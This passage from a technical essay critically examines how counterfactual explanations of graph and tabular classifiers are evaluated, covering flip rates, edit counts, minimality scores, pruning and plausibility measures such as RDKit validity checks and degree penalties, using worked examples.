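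The same problem affects any score calculated only over successes. On Benzene, another molecule dataset, a surrogate classifier confirmed 100% of D4Explainer's flips, but D4Explainer had flipped only 29% of the graphs.

A better comparison reports the share of all inputs that each explainer flips within one edit, within two edits, and so on. In the example above, A and B both flip 20% of inputs with one edit, but with four edits B flips 100% while A stays at 20%, so B does at least as well as A at every limit. Mohammadi and colleagues compared CF² and CF-GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes roughly this way, measuring necessity at fixed explanation sizes. CF-GNNExplainer did better with small explanations and CF² with larger ones, which a single average for each would have hidden.

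### The same explainer on a different classifier

A flip rate depends on the classifier as well as the explainer. Researchers often train their own classifier for each paper, so the difference between two published flip rates may come from the classifiers.

Bechtoldt and Bender measured this effect on Mutagenicity. They ran each explainer first on the classifier from its own paper and then on a shared GCN that they had trained, keeping the molecules, random seeds and scoring rules the same. The comparison included their own explainer, GDCE-I, which uses a diffusion model and can change atoms and bonds as well as edges.

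| Explainer | Flip rate on its own classifier | Flip rate on the shared classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C2Explainer | 0.984 | 0.688 |
| CF² | 0.820 | 0.622 |
| D4Explainer | 0.296 | 0.154 |
| GDCE-I | 0.908 | 0.970 |

In the main results, D4Explainer's figure on the shared classifier is slightly lower, at 0.138. The drops for C2Explainer and CF² are far larger than the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.03 or less. The swap also changed which method won, since C2Explainer beat GDCE-I when each used its own classifier but lost by a wide margin when they shared one.

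Of the three methods with large losses, only C2Explainer had a near-perfect flip rate on its own classifier, although Bechtoldt and Bender write that the largest losses fell on methods with near-perfect rates. D4Explainer had a flip rate of only 0.296 on its own classifier and lost about half its flips, the largest proportional drop of the three. UCExplainer did better on the shared classifier than on its own.

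The size of C2Explainer's edits changed even more between the two classifiers than its flip rate did. On its own classifier, it added or deleted about 8% as many edges as the original graph contained. On the shared classifier, this rose to 139%. CF², D4Explainer and GDCE-I each changed about the same share of edges on both classifiers. C2Explainer's edits may have grown because its settings suited the classifier its designers had used, but the experiment doesn't test this.

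A classifier's accuracy is not enough to predict the flip rate. Bechtoldt and Bender also trained a network that takes bond types into account. On Mutagenicity it was about as accurate as the GCN (81.3% against 80.6%), but GDCE-I's flip rate was 0.770 with the bond-aware network and 0.970 with the GCN. On Benzene the bond-aware network was more accurate than the GCN, and the flip rate was higher, at 0.948 against 0.888.

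Mohammadi and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they tried to reproduce CF²'s results. Its necessity score ranged from 0.58 to 0.90, depending on how well the classifier performed and how they had prepared the data. Because data preparation also varied, this range isolates the classifier's effect less cleanly than the swap does. But a gap of 0.32 for one explainer is larger than many reported gaps between different explainers. To compare explainers fairly, researchers need to test them on at least the same classifier, and they need several classifiers to show that one explainer is generally better.

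### Evidence from the classifier itself

The main argument for the flip test is that it queries the model being explained. Anyone with access to the classifier and the edited input can check whether the prediction flips, without assuming which features the classifier ought to use.

An example from Verma and colleagues shows why testing for a flip is valuable. For a ring node in Tree-Cycles, the expected counterfactual breaks the ring, which CF-GNNExplainer did by deleting an edge. InduCE instead added an edge that left the ring intact, and the prediction still flipped. This exposed a mistake in the classifier, which no longer recognised that the node was in a ring. An evaluator who only accepted changes to the ring's own edges would have marked InduCE's explanation wrong.

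A single flip shows only that one edit was enough to change the prediction for one input, with everything else held fixed. It doesn't show the classifier's general rule. For example, if adding a link to a billionaire gets Alice her loan, the cause may be the extra connection or the billionaire's income.

To tell whether the classifier counts connections or relies on neighbours' incomes, we could link Alice to someone with a very low income instead. The prediction should flip again only in the first case, so a failed flip would be as informative as a successful one. The flip rate doesn't reflect this second test, because Alice already counts as a success after the first edit.

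## Counting the edits

The usual measure of an edit's size is the number of edges the explainer added or deleted. If E is the original set of edges and E′ the edited set, then

edits = |E △ E′|

where E △ E′ contains every edge that is in one set but not in the other. Zhang and colleagues write the same number as ‖ΔA‖₀, the number of changed entries in the adjacency matrix. Taken literally, this would count most edits twice, because an edge without a direction fills two entries in the matrix.

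To compare graphs of different sizes, researchers often divide by the number of edges in the original graph:

fraction changed = |E △ E′| / |E|

The result depends on which edges go into E. Alice's new edge is a third of her own three connections, but less than 0.1% of those in the whole network. Even for the same graph, papers can report different values of |E|. For Tree-Cycles, Zhang and colleagues list 1,940 edges and Villia and colleagues list 971, probably because only one group counts each edge once. Deleting one edge would then give fractions that differ by a factor of two.

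Neither formula registers a change to an atom or to the type of a bond. Bechtoldt and Bender therefore report three separate scores:

edge sparsity = max(1 − |E △ E′| / |E|, 0)

node-type sparsity = 1 − (nodes whose type changed) / (all nodes)

edge-type sparsity = 1 − (kept edges whose type changed) / (all kept edges)

Higher scores are better, and 1 means no change. Suppose an explainer starts with a molecule of 20 atoms and 20 bonds. It deletes one bond, changes one carbon to nitrogen, and changes one of the 19 remaining bonds from single to double. The scores are 0.95, 0.95 and about 0.947, respectively.

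The edge formula needs a floor of zero because an explainer can add more edges than the graph originally had. On the shared Mutagenicity classifier, C2Explainer's changes came to 139% of the original edges, which scores 0, the same as changing exactly 100%. The score also depends on the order of calculation. If an explainer changes 20% of the edges in one graph and 260% in another, scoring each graph and then averaging gives 0.4, while averaging the changes first gives 0.

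### Features changed and distance moved

An edit to tabular data can be small in the number of features it changes (sparsity) or in how far their values move (proximity). Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, note that some explainers minimise the number of changed features, while others allow more features to change if the total movement is small.

Suppose a bank rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, and either change in the table would get the loan approved. The distance is Manhattan distance, which adds up the size of the change in each feature. Each change is first divided by the feature's range, which we assume is £100,000 for income and £50,000 for debt.

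| Change | Features changed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income to £45,000 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Income to £33,000 and debt to £8,000 | 2 | 0.07 |

The higher income scores better on sparsity, but the combined change scores better on proximity. Gower distance, another common choice, averages the rescaled changes over all features. It can include categories such as type of job, which count as 1 if they change and 0 if they don't.

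Counting the changed features doesn't measure how large each change is. Wachter and colleagues' two counterfactuals for the law student each changed two features, but one lowered the grade average by 1.6 and the other by 0.1.

The choice of distance also affects how many features change. Suppose a classifier's score has to rise by 1, and each unit of feature A adds 3 to it while each unit of feature B adds 4. The smallest change in Manhattan distance moves only B, by 0.25, because B has more effect per unit. The smallest change in straight-line distance moves both features, A by 0.12 and B by 0.16, for a distance of 0.2.

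For edges, sparsity and proximity are the same. An edge is either present or absent, so every change has size 1 and the total distance equals the number of edits. The two measures can differ when an explainer can also change a numerical node feature, such as a person's income.

### Reasons to prefer few edits

Short explanations are easier to read. Bechtoldt and Bender use their sparsity scores to measure understandability, reasoning that a reader should be able to take in an explanation quickly. The idea is also common well outside graph research. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and made parsimony one of its seven quality criteria. Amgoud and Cooper also cite research in which people preferred short explanations.

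Few edits also make it easier to tell what changed the prediction. If there is only one edit, it must have caused the flip. With 30 edits, any of more than a billion subsets might have been enough to cause it. This is a problem for some explainers, such as GIST, which averaged about 30 edits in Villia and colleagues' tests on artificial graphs with only about 25 edges each.

A more philosophical argument comes from David Lewis's account of counterfactual statements. He holds that "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true if kangaroos topple over in the possible worlds most like ours in which they have no tails. Worlds where they also use crutches are too different to count. By analogy, a counterfactual explanation should change the input only where necessary.

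Lewis's account supports staying close to the original, but he measured closeness by overall similarity, not by the number of edits. A molecule with one impossible bond may be less similar to the original, in any sense a chemist cares about, than a real molecule with three changes. Amgoud and Cooper formalise closeness as a threshold. They accept any change that flips the prediction and stays within a chosen distance, even if a smaller change would also flip it.

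### Smallest and irreducible edit sets

A "minimal" explanation can be one where no smaller set of edits would flip the prediction, or only one that contains no unnecessary edits, and papers often don't specify which. A set can meet the second, weaker condition and still be much larger than the smallest set that flips the prediction.

Suppose the information that supports a node's prediction reaches the node through edge a. Two parallel routes lead to a, one through edge b and the other through edge c. Deleting a cuts off the information, and so does deleting both b and c, but deleting only b or only c leaves the other route open.

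| Deleted edges | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
| None | Unchanged |
| b | Unchanged |
| c | Unchanged |
| a | Flips |
| b and c | Flips |
| a and b | Flips |
| a and c | Flips |
| a, b and c | Flips |

The smallest edit set is {a}. The set {b, c} is twice as large but also irreducible, because restoring either edge undoes the flip. With 50 parallel routes instead of two, the smallest set would still have one edit, while another irreducible set would have 50.

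An irreducible set is much easier to verify than a smallest one. To check that a set of k edits is irreducible, an evaluator undoes each edit in turn, which takes k runs of the classifier. To confirm that the set is the smallest, the evaluator has to rule out every smaller set, including sets of edges that the explainer never considered. In a network of 1,000 people, 499,500 pairs could gain or lose an edge, so checking by brute force that no two edits could replace a three-edit explanation would take about 125 billion runs.

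Shortcuts can rule out many of these sets, but Amgoud and Cooper prove that deciding whether an explanation is the smallest is co-NP-complete, even when the classifier is a known logical formula. Given a smaller explanation, we can quickly check that the original is not the smallest, but there is no known quick way to confirm in general that an explanation is the smallest.

### Pruning unnecessary edits

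Zhang and colleagues' explainer searches for edits by giving each candidate a strength, keeping at most κ of the strongest, and adjusting the strengths until the prediction flips and the number of edits settles. Some of the edits found this way may contribute nothing, because the search relies on approximate gradients, so the explainer then removes the unnecessary ones.

The pruning step ranks the edits by how sensitive the explainer's loss is to each one. Working up from the lowest-ranked edit, it undoes each one in turn and reruns the classifier. It restores the edit if the prediction is no longer flipped.

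Suppose the search returns {a, b, c} from the example above. If a has the lowest rank, the algorithm undoes it first, and the prediction stays flipped because b and c are still deleted. Undoing either b or c would then reverse the flip, so the algorithm ends with {b, c}. If b or c has the lowest rank, it ends with {a}. Whether pruning reaches the smallest set therefore depends on the ranking.

The ranking may not be a good guide to this. The part of Zhang and colleagues' loss that encourages a flip drops to zero once the prediction has flipped. If the algorithm calculates the ranking at that point, the ranking reflects only the penalties for the number of edits and for implausibility.

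A single pruning pass can even leave an unnecessary edit in place. Suppose the prediction flips once the edits' combined effect reaches 1. Edit p contributes 0.9, q contributes −1.5 and r contributes 2, for a total of 1.4. Undoing p would lower the total to 0.5, so p stays. Undoing q raises it to 2.9, so q is removed. Undoing r would then lower it to 0.9, so r stays. The pass ends with {p, r}, although r alone would flip the prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe pruning until no more edits can be removed, which would also remove p, but their pseudocode makes only one pass.

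On Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers linked by citations, pruning reduced the average number of edits from 1.71 to 1.62 and left the flip rate at 71%. Pruning removes at least one edit from each explanation it shortens, so at most about 9 in 100 explanations can have contained an unnecessary edit before pruning. Zhang and colleagues consider the shorter running time more useful, since the average run fell from 6.12 to 3.00 seconds.

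Pruning matters more when comparing explainers. The two attack methods in Zhang and colleagues' comparison used all five allowed edits every time, so they look much less sparse than the pruned explainer. Some of those edits were probably unnecessary, and five more classifier runs per explanation would have been enough for a pruning pass. A fairer comparison would prune every method's output before counting the edits.

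### The minimality score

Villia and colleagues measure unnecessary edits directly. They take all subsets of an explanation's edits, apply each subset to the original graph, and calculate

minimality = (subsets that leave the prediction unchanged) / (all subsets)

A high score is supposed to mean that the prediction flips only when most or all of the edits are present. Testing subsets can reveal redundant edits that pruning misses, because undoing two edits together may keep the prediction flipped even when undoing either one alone would flip it back.

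The definition is unclear on whether "all subsets" includes the full set of edits, which always flips the prediction. Including it changes the scores in the example considerably.

| Edit set | Full set included | Full set excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {a} | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| {b, c} | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| {a, b, c} | 3/8 = 0.38 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

Villia and colleagues seem to use both conventions. Explanations with a single edit score 1 in their graph classification tests but 0.5 in their node classification tests, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

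They describe a minimal explanation as the smallest set of edits that flips the prediction, and restate this as a set with no redundant changes. The score cannot show that a set is the smallest, because edits outside the explanation are never tested. If the full set is excluded, {a} and {b, c} both score 1. If it is included, {b, c} scores higher than {a}, and larger sets without redundancy score higher still.

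The score is also insensitive to padding. If 20 irrelevant edits are added to {a}, the prediction flips for exactly half of the subsets, those that contain a. With the full set included, the score is 0.5, the same as for {a} alone. Padding {b, c} with 20 irrelevant edits gives about 0.75 under either convention. This 22-edit explanation therefore scores higher than {a} with one irrelevant edit, which scores at most 0.67.

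A simpler alternative is to prune each explanation and report the number of edits before and after. The difference is the number of unnecessary edits, and the final count is the size of the pruned explanation.

### Two explainers that follow from two definitions

Amgoud and Cooper show that the choice between smallest and irreducible sets defines two different explainers. Their framework covers inputs with finitely many features, each with finitely many possible values. An explainer is a function that returns a possibly empty set of explanations for each input.

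One explainer returns the changes that flip the prediction while altering the fewest features. The other returns every flipping change for which altering only some of the same features could not flip the prediction. Suppose the features are edges a, b and c. Altering a flips the prediction, as does altering b and c together, but altering b or c alone does not. The first explainer returns only {a}, while the second returns {a} and {b, c}. The second always returns everything the first does.

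Amgoud and Cooper's own example doesn't show the difference, because the explainers always agree when there are only two features. Its classifier uses the temperature and a friend's favourite activity to choose between the beach, the mountains and the cinema. If changing one feature is enough to change the prediction, both explainers exclude any explanation that changes the two together, and if neither feature is enough alone, both have to change the pair. The smallest example in which they differ has three features, like the one with a, b and c.

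The two explainers both satisfy three axioms: they always return an answer, they only propose values that differ from the original ones, and their changes flip the prediction. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies these axioms exactly when it returns the top of some ranking that places all such flipping changes above everything else. Nearly all existing counterfactual explainers fit this description, so they differ only in how they rank the changes that flip the prediction.

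Ranking by number of edits places {a} above {b, c}. Ranking by subsets leaves them unordered, since neither contains the other. Ranking by distance can put {b, c} first, as when deleting a adds 5 to the distance and deleting b or c adds 1.

With numerical features, even "irreducible" has more than one meaning. In the loan example, raising income to £33,000 and cutting debt to £8,000 may be irreducible in the sense that dropping either change loses the approval. But Amgoud and Cooper's subset-based explainer rejects this pair of changes, because a larger rise in income would secure approval without any change to debt. Their definition compares explanations only by which features change, regardless of the size of each change.

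Amgoud and Cooper also prove that no explainer can both return an answer for every input and guarantee that changing the features it names will change the prediction, whatever their new values. Their example classifier chooses the beach on any hot day. "If it had not been hot" explains this choice in one condition that covers both mild and freezing weather. Such explanations are compact, but they don't always exist. On a freezing day, the classifier chooses the cinema for a friend who likes reading, and no set of features guarantees a different choice. The problem doesn't arise for edges, because an edge has only one other state.

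### Changes that an edge count leaves out

Edge sparsity doesn't count changes to node features or bond types, so an explainer that makes only those changes gets a perfect score however many it makes. UCExplainer scored 1.000 for edge sparsity on all four of Bechtoldt and Bender's datasets. Yet on Benzene, with the classifier that uses bond types, it changed the type of 54% of the atoms and 63% of the bonds.

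A perfect edge score can also come from a small and sensible edit. In the Benzene dataset, a molecule's label depends on whether it contains a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms. GDCE-I often removed the ring by replacing one carbon with nitrogen, and about 75% of its flips on this dataset involved no added or deleted edge. An explainer that can only delete edges would have to break the ring, which would worsen its edge score. The node-type score distinguishes GDCE-I from UCExplainer here, because GDCE-I changed only about 12% of the atoms with the same classifier.

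Reporting all three scores still doesn't show how much an edit matters. In a graph that leaves out hydrogen atoms, ethanol is a chain of two carbons and an oxygen, joined by single bonds. If an explainer changes the bond to the oxygen into a double bond, the molecule becomes acetaldehyde, the toxic substance the liver produces when it breaks down alcohol. Edge sparsity and node-type sparsity are both 1, and edge-type sparsity is 0.5 because one of the two bonds changed. The same kind of change in a molecule with 30 bonds would have an edge-type sparsity of 0.97.

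Many explainers cannot represent this edit. Bechtoldt and Bender point out that an adjacency matrix of 0s and 1s records single and double bonds in the same way, which discards information that determines what the molecule is.

### When additions cost more than deletions

A plain count treats adding an edge and deleting one as equally easy. A loan applicant may find it easier to end a connection than to make a new one. In a citation network, as Zhang and colleagues note, adding a citation to a published paper may be implausible, although removing one is hardly easier.

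They tested unequal costs on Cora by replacing the limit on the number of edits with

C × (edges added) + (edges deleted) ≤ 20

and raising C, the cost of an addition, from 0.5 to 21. The averages in the table cover only papers whose predictions the explainer managed to flip.

| Cost of an addition | Flip rate | Mean additions | Mean deletions | Mean edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
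| 1 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 1.82 |
| 15 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| 21 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The flip rate hardly changes until a single addition uses up the whole budget. When an addition counts as 15 deletions, the explainer can still combine one addition with up to five deletions. At 20, it can make either one addition or only deletions, and the flip rate falls by 15 percentage points. At 21, it cannot add any edges, and the rate falls by another 12 points. Zhang and colleagues write that values of 20 or more restrict the search to deletions, but at 20 about half of the successful explanations still consisted of a single added edge.

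The cost therefore does more to rule out additions than to discourage them. With budgets of 5 and 10, the flip rate also fell to just over 50% when one addition used the whole budget, and to just over 40% when it exceeded the budget. While additions fit within the budget, the explainer has little reason to avoid them, because the formula only limits the total cost and doesn't favour lower totals within that limit.

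The average number of edits is 1.78 in both the first and last rows of the table, even though the flip rate fell from 0.70 to 0.42 and additions disappeared. Weighting each edit by its penalty would show a difference. The explanations found with a penalty of 15 per addition have an average total penalty of about 10.2, compared with 1.8 for the deletion-only explanations in the last row.

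## Measuring whether the edited input is realistic

A plausibility measure scores how realistic the edited input is, so it should distinguish linking Alice to a peer from linking her to a billionaire. A larger penalty for added edges can't do this, because both edits receive the same penalty.

### Two meanings of plausibility

Many researchers, especially those who work on text, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which allows an explanation to be plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong and the explanation misdescribes how the model reached it. The paper notes that rewarding this kind of plausibility might encourage deception.

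Evaluators often measure plausibility by comparing the words an explainer chooses as important with those a human chooses. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) lists several scores, including intersection over union, which is the number of words both chose divided by the number at least one chose. If each chooses four words and three are the same, the score is 3/5, or 0.6.

For counterfactuals, plausibility usually means realism. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) requires a plausible counterfactual to be a possible state of being, whether or not a reader would accept it as a reason. For example, an edit that turns a molecule into a well-known drug is realistic even if no chemist would have expected it to change the prediction.

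Researchers also disagree about what makes an edited input realistic. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) distinguishes methods that rely on closeness to the original input from those designed to make the edited input represent its domain or resemble a typical member of the new class.

Closeness to the original is the weakest of these grounds for judging an edited input realistic. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) compares two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. One is another real recording, at a distance of 38.29 from the original. The other is an artificial edit at a distance of only 3.88, but it contains a sudden spike, and an outlier detector flagged it as unlike the rest of the data.

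Some psychological evidence does support closeness as a guide to what people find believable. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) cites research in which people found an imagined event more plausible the more similar it seemed to what had really happened. But being close to the original input doesn't make the spike a possible brain signal.

### Checking edits against domain rules

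The most direct test of realism is to check the edited input against rules that real inputs satisfy. In a citation network, for example, a paper can't cite one that appeared later. Chemistry has unusually clear rules, which is why Bechtoldt and Bender focus on molecules.

The main rule concerns valence, the number of bonds an atom can form. A neutral carbon atom forms four, with a double bond counting as two. If a carbon already has one double bond and two single bonds, adding another single bond brings the total to five, which is impossible. Bechtoldt and Bender check this with RDKit, a chemistry program that rejects the edited graph as a molecule if an atom has too many bonds or the bond types don't fit together.

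Most of the explainers that Bechtoldt and Bender compare record only whether two atoms share a bond, so the evaluator has to choose a type for each new bond. CF² only deletes bonds, so the remaining ones keep their original types. C2Explainer, D4Explainer and XPlore can also add bonds, and Bechtoldt and Bender treat every added bond as single. Single bonds are the most common type in both of their molecule datasets (81% of bonds in Mutagenicity and 56% in Benzene) and use the least valence. This convention is generous to the explainers, because an atom that exceeds its valence with an added single bond would also exceed it with a double bond.

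The table gives the results on Mutagenicity with the shared GCN. Bechtoldt and Bender define the pass rate as the share of counterfactuals that RDKit accepts, but their conclusion describes their own 0.744 as the share that also flips a surrogate classifier, a second model trained separately. The other numbers fit the description in the conclusion. The same run scores 0.816 when a counterfactual only has to be a valid molecule and flip the original classifier. The last column divides the pass rate by the share of molecules with a confirmed flip.

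| Explainer | Flips confirmed by the surrogate | Pass rate | Confirmed flips that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDCE-I | 0.886 | 0.744 | 84% |
| CF² | 0.510 | 0.508 | nearly 100% |
| D4Explainer | 0.132 | 0.120 | 91% |
| UCExplainer | 0.148 | 0.088 | 59% |
| XPlore | 0.586 | 0.050 | 9% |
| C2Explainer | 0.558 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

GDCE-I, Bechtoldt and Bender's own explainer, has the highest pass rate because it finds many flips. Among confirmed flips, however, CF² and D4Explainer produce valid molecules more often than GDCE-I does.

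CF²'s near-perfect share of valid molecules reflects the validity rule more than the quality of CF²'s edits. On average, CF² deletes about 60% of a molecule's bonds. Deleting a bond can't give an atom too many bonds, and RDKit assumes that hydrogen atoms fill any gaps. RDKit also accepts a molecule in several disconnected pieces, so a set of small fragments can pass. Bechtoldt and Bender themselves criticise explainers that only delete edges for producing such fragments. XPlore changes fewer bonds, about 39%, but it can also add them, and few of its results are valid.

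The result for CF² is reversed on Benzene, where it flips 57% of predictions but RDKit accepts none of the edited molecules. The class label depends on a benzene ring, so CF² often has to break one. The bonds in the ring are typed as aromatic, which RDKit accepts only in a complete ring system. If CF² deletes one of the six bonds, the other five are still typed as aromatic, so RDKit rejects the molecule. A chemist could retype those five as alternating double and single bonds, which would give an ordinary open chain. CF²'s score of zero is therefore probably due more to how the bonds are typed than to whether the molecules are chemically possible.

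RDKit also rejects some of the original molecules. In Mutagenicity, 97.6% pass, and in Benzene, 89% do. The Benzene figure is low because the dataset cuts molecules off at 25 atoms, which leaves some rings incomplete. Bechtoldt and Bender advise comparing the counterfactuals' pass rates with these figures instead of with 100%.

An explainer can also flip more predictions while producing less realistic inputs. GDCE-I has a setting that controls how strongly it steers a molecule towards the new class. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased the flip rate from 0.740 to 0.998 but reduced the share of flipped molecules that passed RDKit's checks from 85% to 78%.

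A molecule that passes may still be unstable or impossible to make. Bechtoldt and Bender add that many properties chemists care about depend on a molecule's three-dimensional shape, which the graph doesn't include.

### Comparing edits with real data

Most domains have no rules as clear as valence, so researchers compare the edited input with real examples. One simple measure is the distance to the nearest real example in the new class. A short distance shows that at least one similar input exists, but a single corrupt record can make an absurd input look realistic.

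Averaging the distance over many examples reduces this problem but creates another. Suppose half of a bank's approved applicants have no savings and the other half have £100,000. An applicant with no savings and an applicant with £50,000 are both £50,000 away from the approved group on average, even though the second resembles nobody in it.

The local outlier factor compares how crowded the data are around the edited input with how crowded they are around its neighbours. Roughly, it divides the typical distance from the input to its nearest neighbours by the typical distance from those neighbours to their own nearest neighbours. An ordinary point scores about 1. If the distances are 2 and 0.5, the factor is about 4, which suggests an outlier. Using a ratio allows for regions where real examples are naturally spread out, but an input in a nearly empty region can also score about 1 if its few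 neighbours are equally isolated.

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them. After training on real data, it usually reconstructs familiar inputs well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unrealistic input. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for tabular data. However, the error can be small for an unrealistic input that is simple, such as a blank image when every training image shows a digit.

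The most ambitious approach estimates the probability density of the data, which is high where real examples are common. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a normalizing flow for this in a benchmark of 14 explainers on 18 tabular datasets. The flow is a network that learns a reversible transformation between the data and a simple bell-shaped distribution. Because the density of the simple distribution is known, the transformation gives the density at any input. *CEL* fits the flow to examples labelled with the classifier's own predictions, so the density at an edited input reflects how typical it is of the inputs that the classifier assigns to the new class.

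A real person with an unusual combination of features gets a low density, so this measure doesn't separate rare inputs from impossible ones. Density values are also hard to interpret because they depend on the units. If we record income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the natural logarithm of the density falls by about 6.9 for every input. Densities are only comparable within one dataset with fixed scaling.

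No explainer in the benchmark was best at everything. CADEX found the closest counterfactuals, but they lay in less dense regions than those found by PPCEF and CCHVAE. PPCEF's high density is not independent evidence of realism, because PPCEF itself uses a normalizing flow in its search.

*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) similarly uses the local outlier factor, giving an infinite penalty to any candidate that counts as an outlier. This is a sensible way to avoid strange inputs, but a good local outlier factor then mainly confirms that the filter worked.

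All these methods measure how realistic the edited input is, but not whether a person could make the change. For example, a 30-year-old applicant with a degree is realistic, but a 50-year-old can't become one. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore treats feasibility as a separate property, which requires a path from the original input to the counterfactual through existing examples. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* instead proposes evaluating plausibility with longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time and record changes they actually made.

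### Degree and clustering penalties

Distances and densities are harder to define for graphs than for rows in a table. Zhang and colleagues instead measure how an edit changes two simple statistics. A node's degree is its number of edges, and its clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that have an edge between them. Their penalties are

degree penalty = Σ |new degree − old degree| / (1 + old degree)

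clustering penalty = Σ |new clustering − old clustering|

where the sums run over the nodes in the part of the graph around the target. They combine the penalties and convert the total into a plausibility score:

L = 1.5 × degree penalty + clustering penalty

S = 2 / (1 + e^L)

With no change, L is 0 and S is 1. As the penalties grow, S falls towards 0.

Zhang and colleagues don't report scores for Alice's two possible links, but we can calculate them from the formula. We assume that the peer has 4 connections and the billionaire is a hub with 99. We ignore clustering and count only the change in degree for both people.

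| New link | Alice's penalty | Other person's penalty | L | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer with 4 connections | 1/4 | 1/5 | 0.675 | 0.67 |
| Hub with 99 connections | 1/4 | 1/100 | 0.39 | 0.81 |

The link that was supposed to be implausible gets the better score. The formula divides each change by the person's existing degree, so adding a connection to someone who already has 99 barely affects the score. If we count only Alice's change, both links score 0.81, so the link to the peer still doesn't score better.

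The clustering penalty doesn't reliably correct this. If Alice and her new contact have no neighbours in common, the link lowers the peer's clustering coefficient by 40% of its previous value but the hub's by only 2%. A peer who shares friends with Alice might score better. The formula also ignores income, so a billionaire with four connections and the same pattern of friendships would score the same as the peer.

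### Penalizing change instead of unrealistic results

Zhang and colleagues' score measures how far the edited graph differs from the original, not how realistic it is. The score falls even when an edit corrects an error in the data, and an unrealistic graph scores 1 if it is left unedited.

More edits usually mean more change, so the plausibility score partly measures the same thing as the edit count. On Cora, the two attack methods always used all five allowed edits and scored 0.13 and 0.10, while Zhang and colleagues' explainer averaged 1.63 edits and scored 0.75. But the edit count doesn't fully determine the score, since CF² scored 0.61 and InduCE scored 0.27 with the same average of 2.66 edits.

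The same number of edits can also score much higher in a denser network. GOttack, one of the attack methods, made five edits per paper on both Cora and ogbn-arxiv, a larger citation network, but scored 0.10 on Cora and 0.62 on ogbn-arxiv. Papers average about 4 edges in Cora and about 13 in ogbn-arxiv. Based only on the change in a paper's degree, adding five edges gives a score of 0.36 for a paper with 4 edges and 0.74 for one with 13. The formula would therefore give GOttack a higher score on ogbn-arxiv even if its edits were no more realistic there.

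Changes in degree can also cancel out. If Alice loses one friend and gains another, she still has three connections, so her degree penalty is zero despite the two edits. This may explain why the plausibility score worsened from 0.72 to 0.62 in the Cora experiment with unequal costs when the cost ruled out additions, a restriction meant to make the edits more realistic. The average number of edits stayed the same, but the two scores cover different sets of papers because the explainer flipped fewer predictions without additions.

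### Optimizing the score

Zhang and colleagues' explainer also minimises these penalties during its search, using the same formulas and weights as the evaluation. They compare it with methods designed for other goals. A high plausibility score for their explainer is therefore partly a result of optimising for that score.

An experiment on Cora suggests this direct advantage is fairly small. When Zhang and colleagues removed the plausibility penalty from the search, the average score fell from 0.75 to 0.71, still above the 0.68 of C2Explainer, the best of the other methods on that dataset. The high score probably comes more from making few edits than from optimizing the penalty.

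Zhang and colleagues' explainer has an average rank of 2.40 among ten methods, compared with 4.67 for the next best, CF-GNNExplainer. This figure averages ranks for flip rate, drop in confidence, number of edits, plausibility and running time over six datasets. The explainer ranks at or near the top on every measure except running time, where its average rank is 7.3.

If we leave out plausibility and average the other four ranks, Zhang and colleagues' explainer still leads clearly, with 2.70. Nettack, a method for attacking GNNs, comes second with about 4.8, whereas another explainer is second when plausibility is included.

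Plausibility matters more on Tree-Cycles, the network with planted rings. C2Explainer flipped 74% of predictions there, while Zhang and colleagues' explainer flipped only 58%. Zhang and colleagues cite two points in their explainer's favour: its much higher plausibility (0.64 against 0.14) and its smaller edits (1.29 on average against 3.09).

These two advantages may be largely the same one. If every node involved has three edges, one edit changes the degree of two nodes by a quarter each, which gives a plausibility score of 0.64. Three edits involving six different nodes give 0.19. These scores are close to the reported ones, yet they depend only on the number of edits. I would therefore treat the Tree-Cycles result as a trade-off between more flips and fewer edits, with little separate evidence about realism.

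One reason Zhang and colleagues give for having a plausibility penalty is that an old paper can't cite a newer one, yet neither of their penalty formulas uses dates. They acknowledge that the penalties may only partly prevent unrealistic explanations because they ignore such domain-specific constraints. They suggest that pruning helps by removing unnecessary edits, some of which may be implausible, but pruning keeps any implausible edit that the flip depends on.

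### Whether the measures agree

If several measures all captured realism, they should rank edited inputs in roughly the same order. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested this on images. They ran five explainers on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, using nine neural networks and trying every possible new class. They then compared three measures of plausibility:

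- IM1 uses two autoencoders, one trained on the new class and one on the original class. It divides the first one's reconstruction error by the second's, so a low value is better.
- "Implausibility" is normally the average distance from the edited image to real images of the new class. Kareem and colleagues replace distance with a measure of similarity, so a high value is better despite the name.
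- Moran's I measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values. It is close to 1 for smooth patterns, 0 for random noise and −1 for a checkerboard.

Kareem and colleagues propose using Moran's I to detect images with unnatural textures. In one example, the explainer alibi-Proto-CF turned a 7 into a 3 but left a checkerboard pattern in one corner. Moran's I fell from 0.723 for the original image to 0.451 for the edited one. Three other explainers' versions of the same image scored between 0.685 and 0.728.

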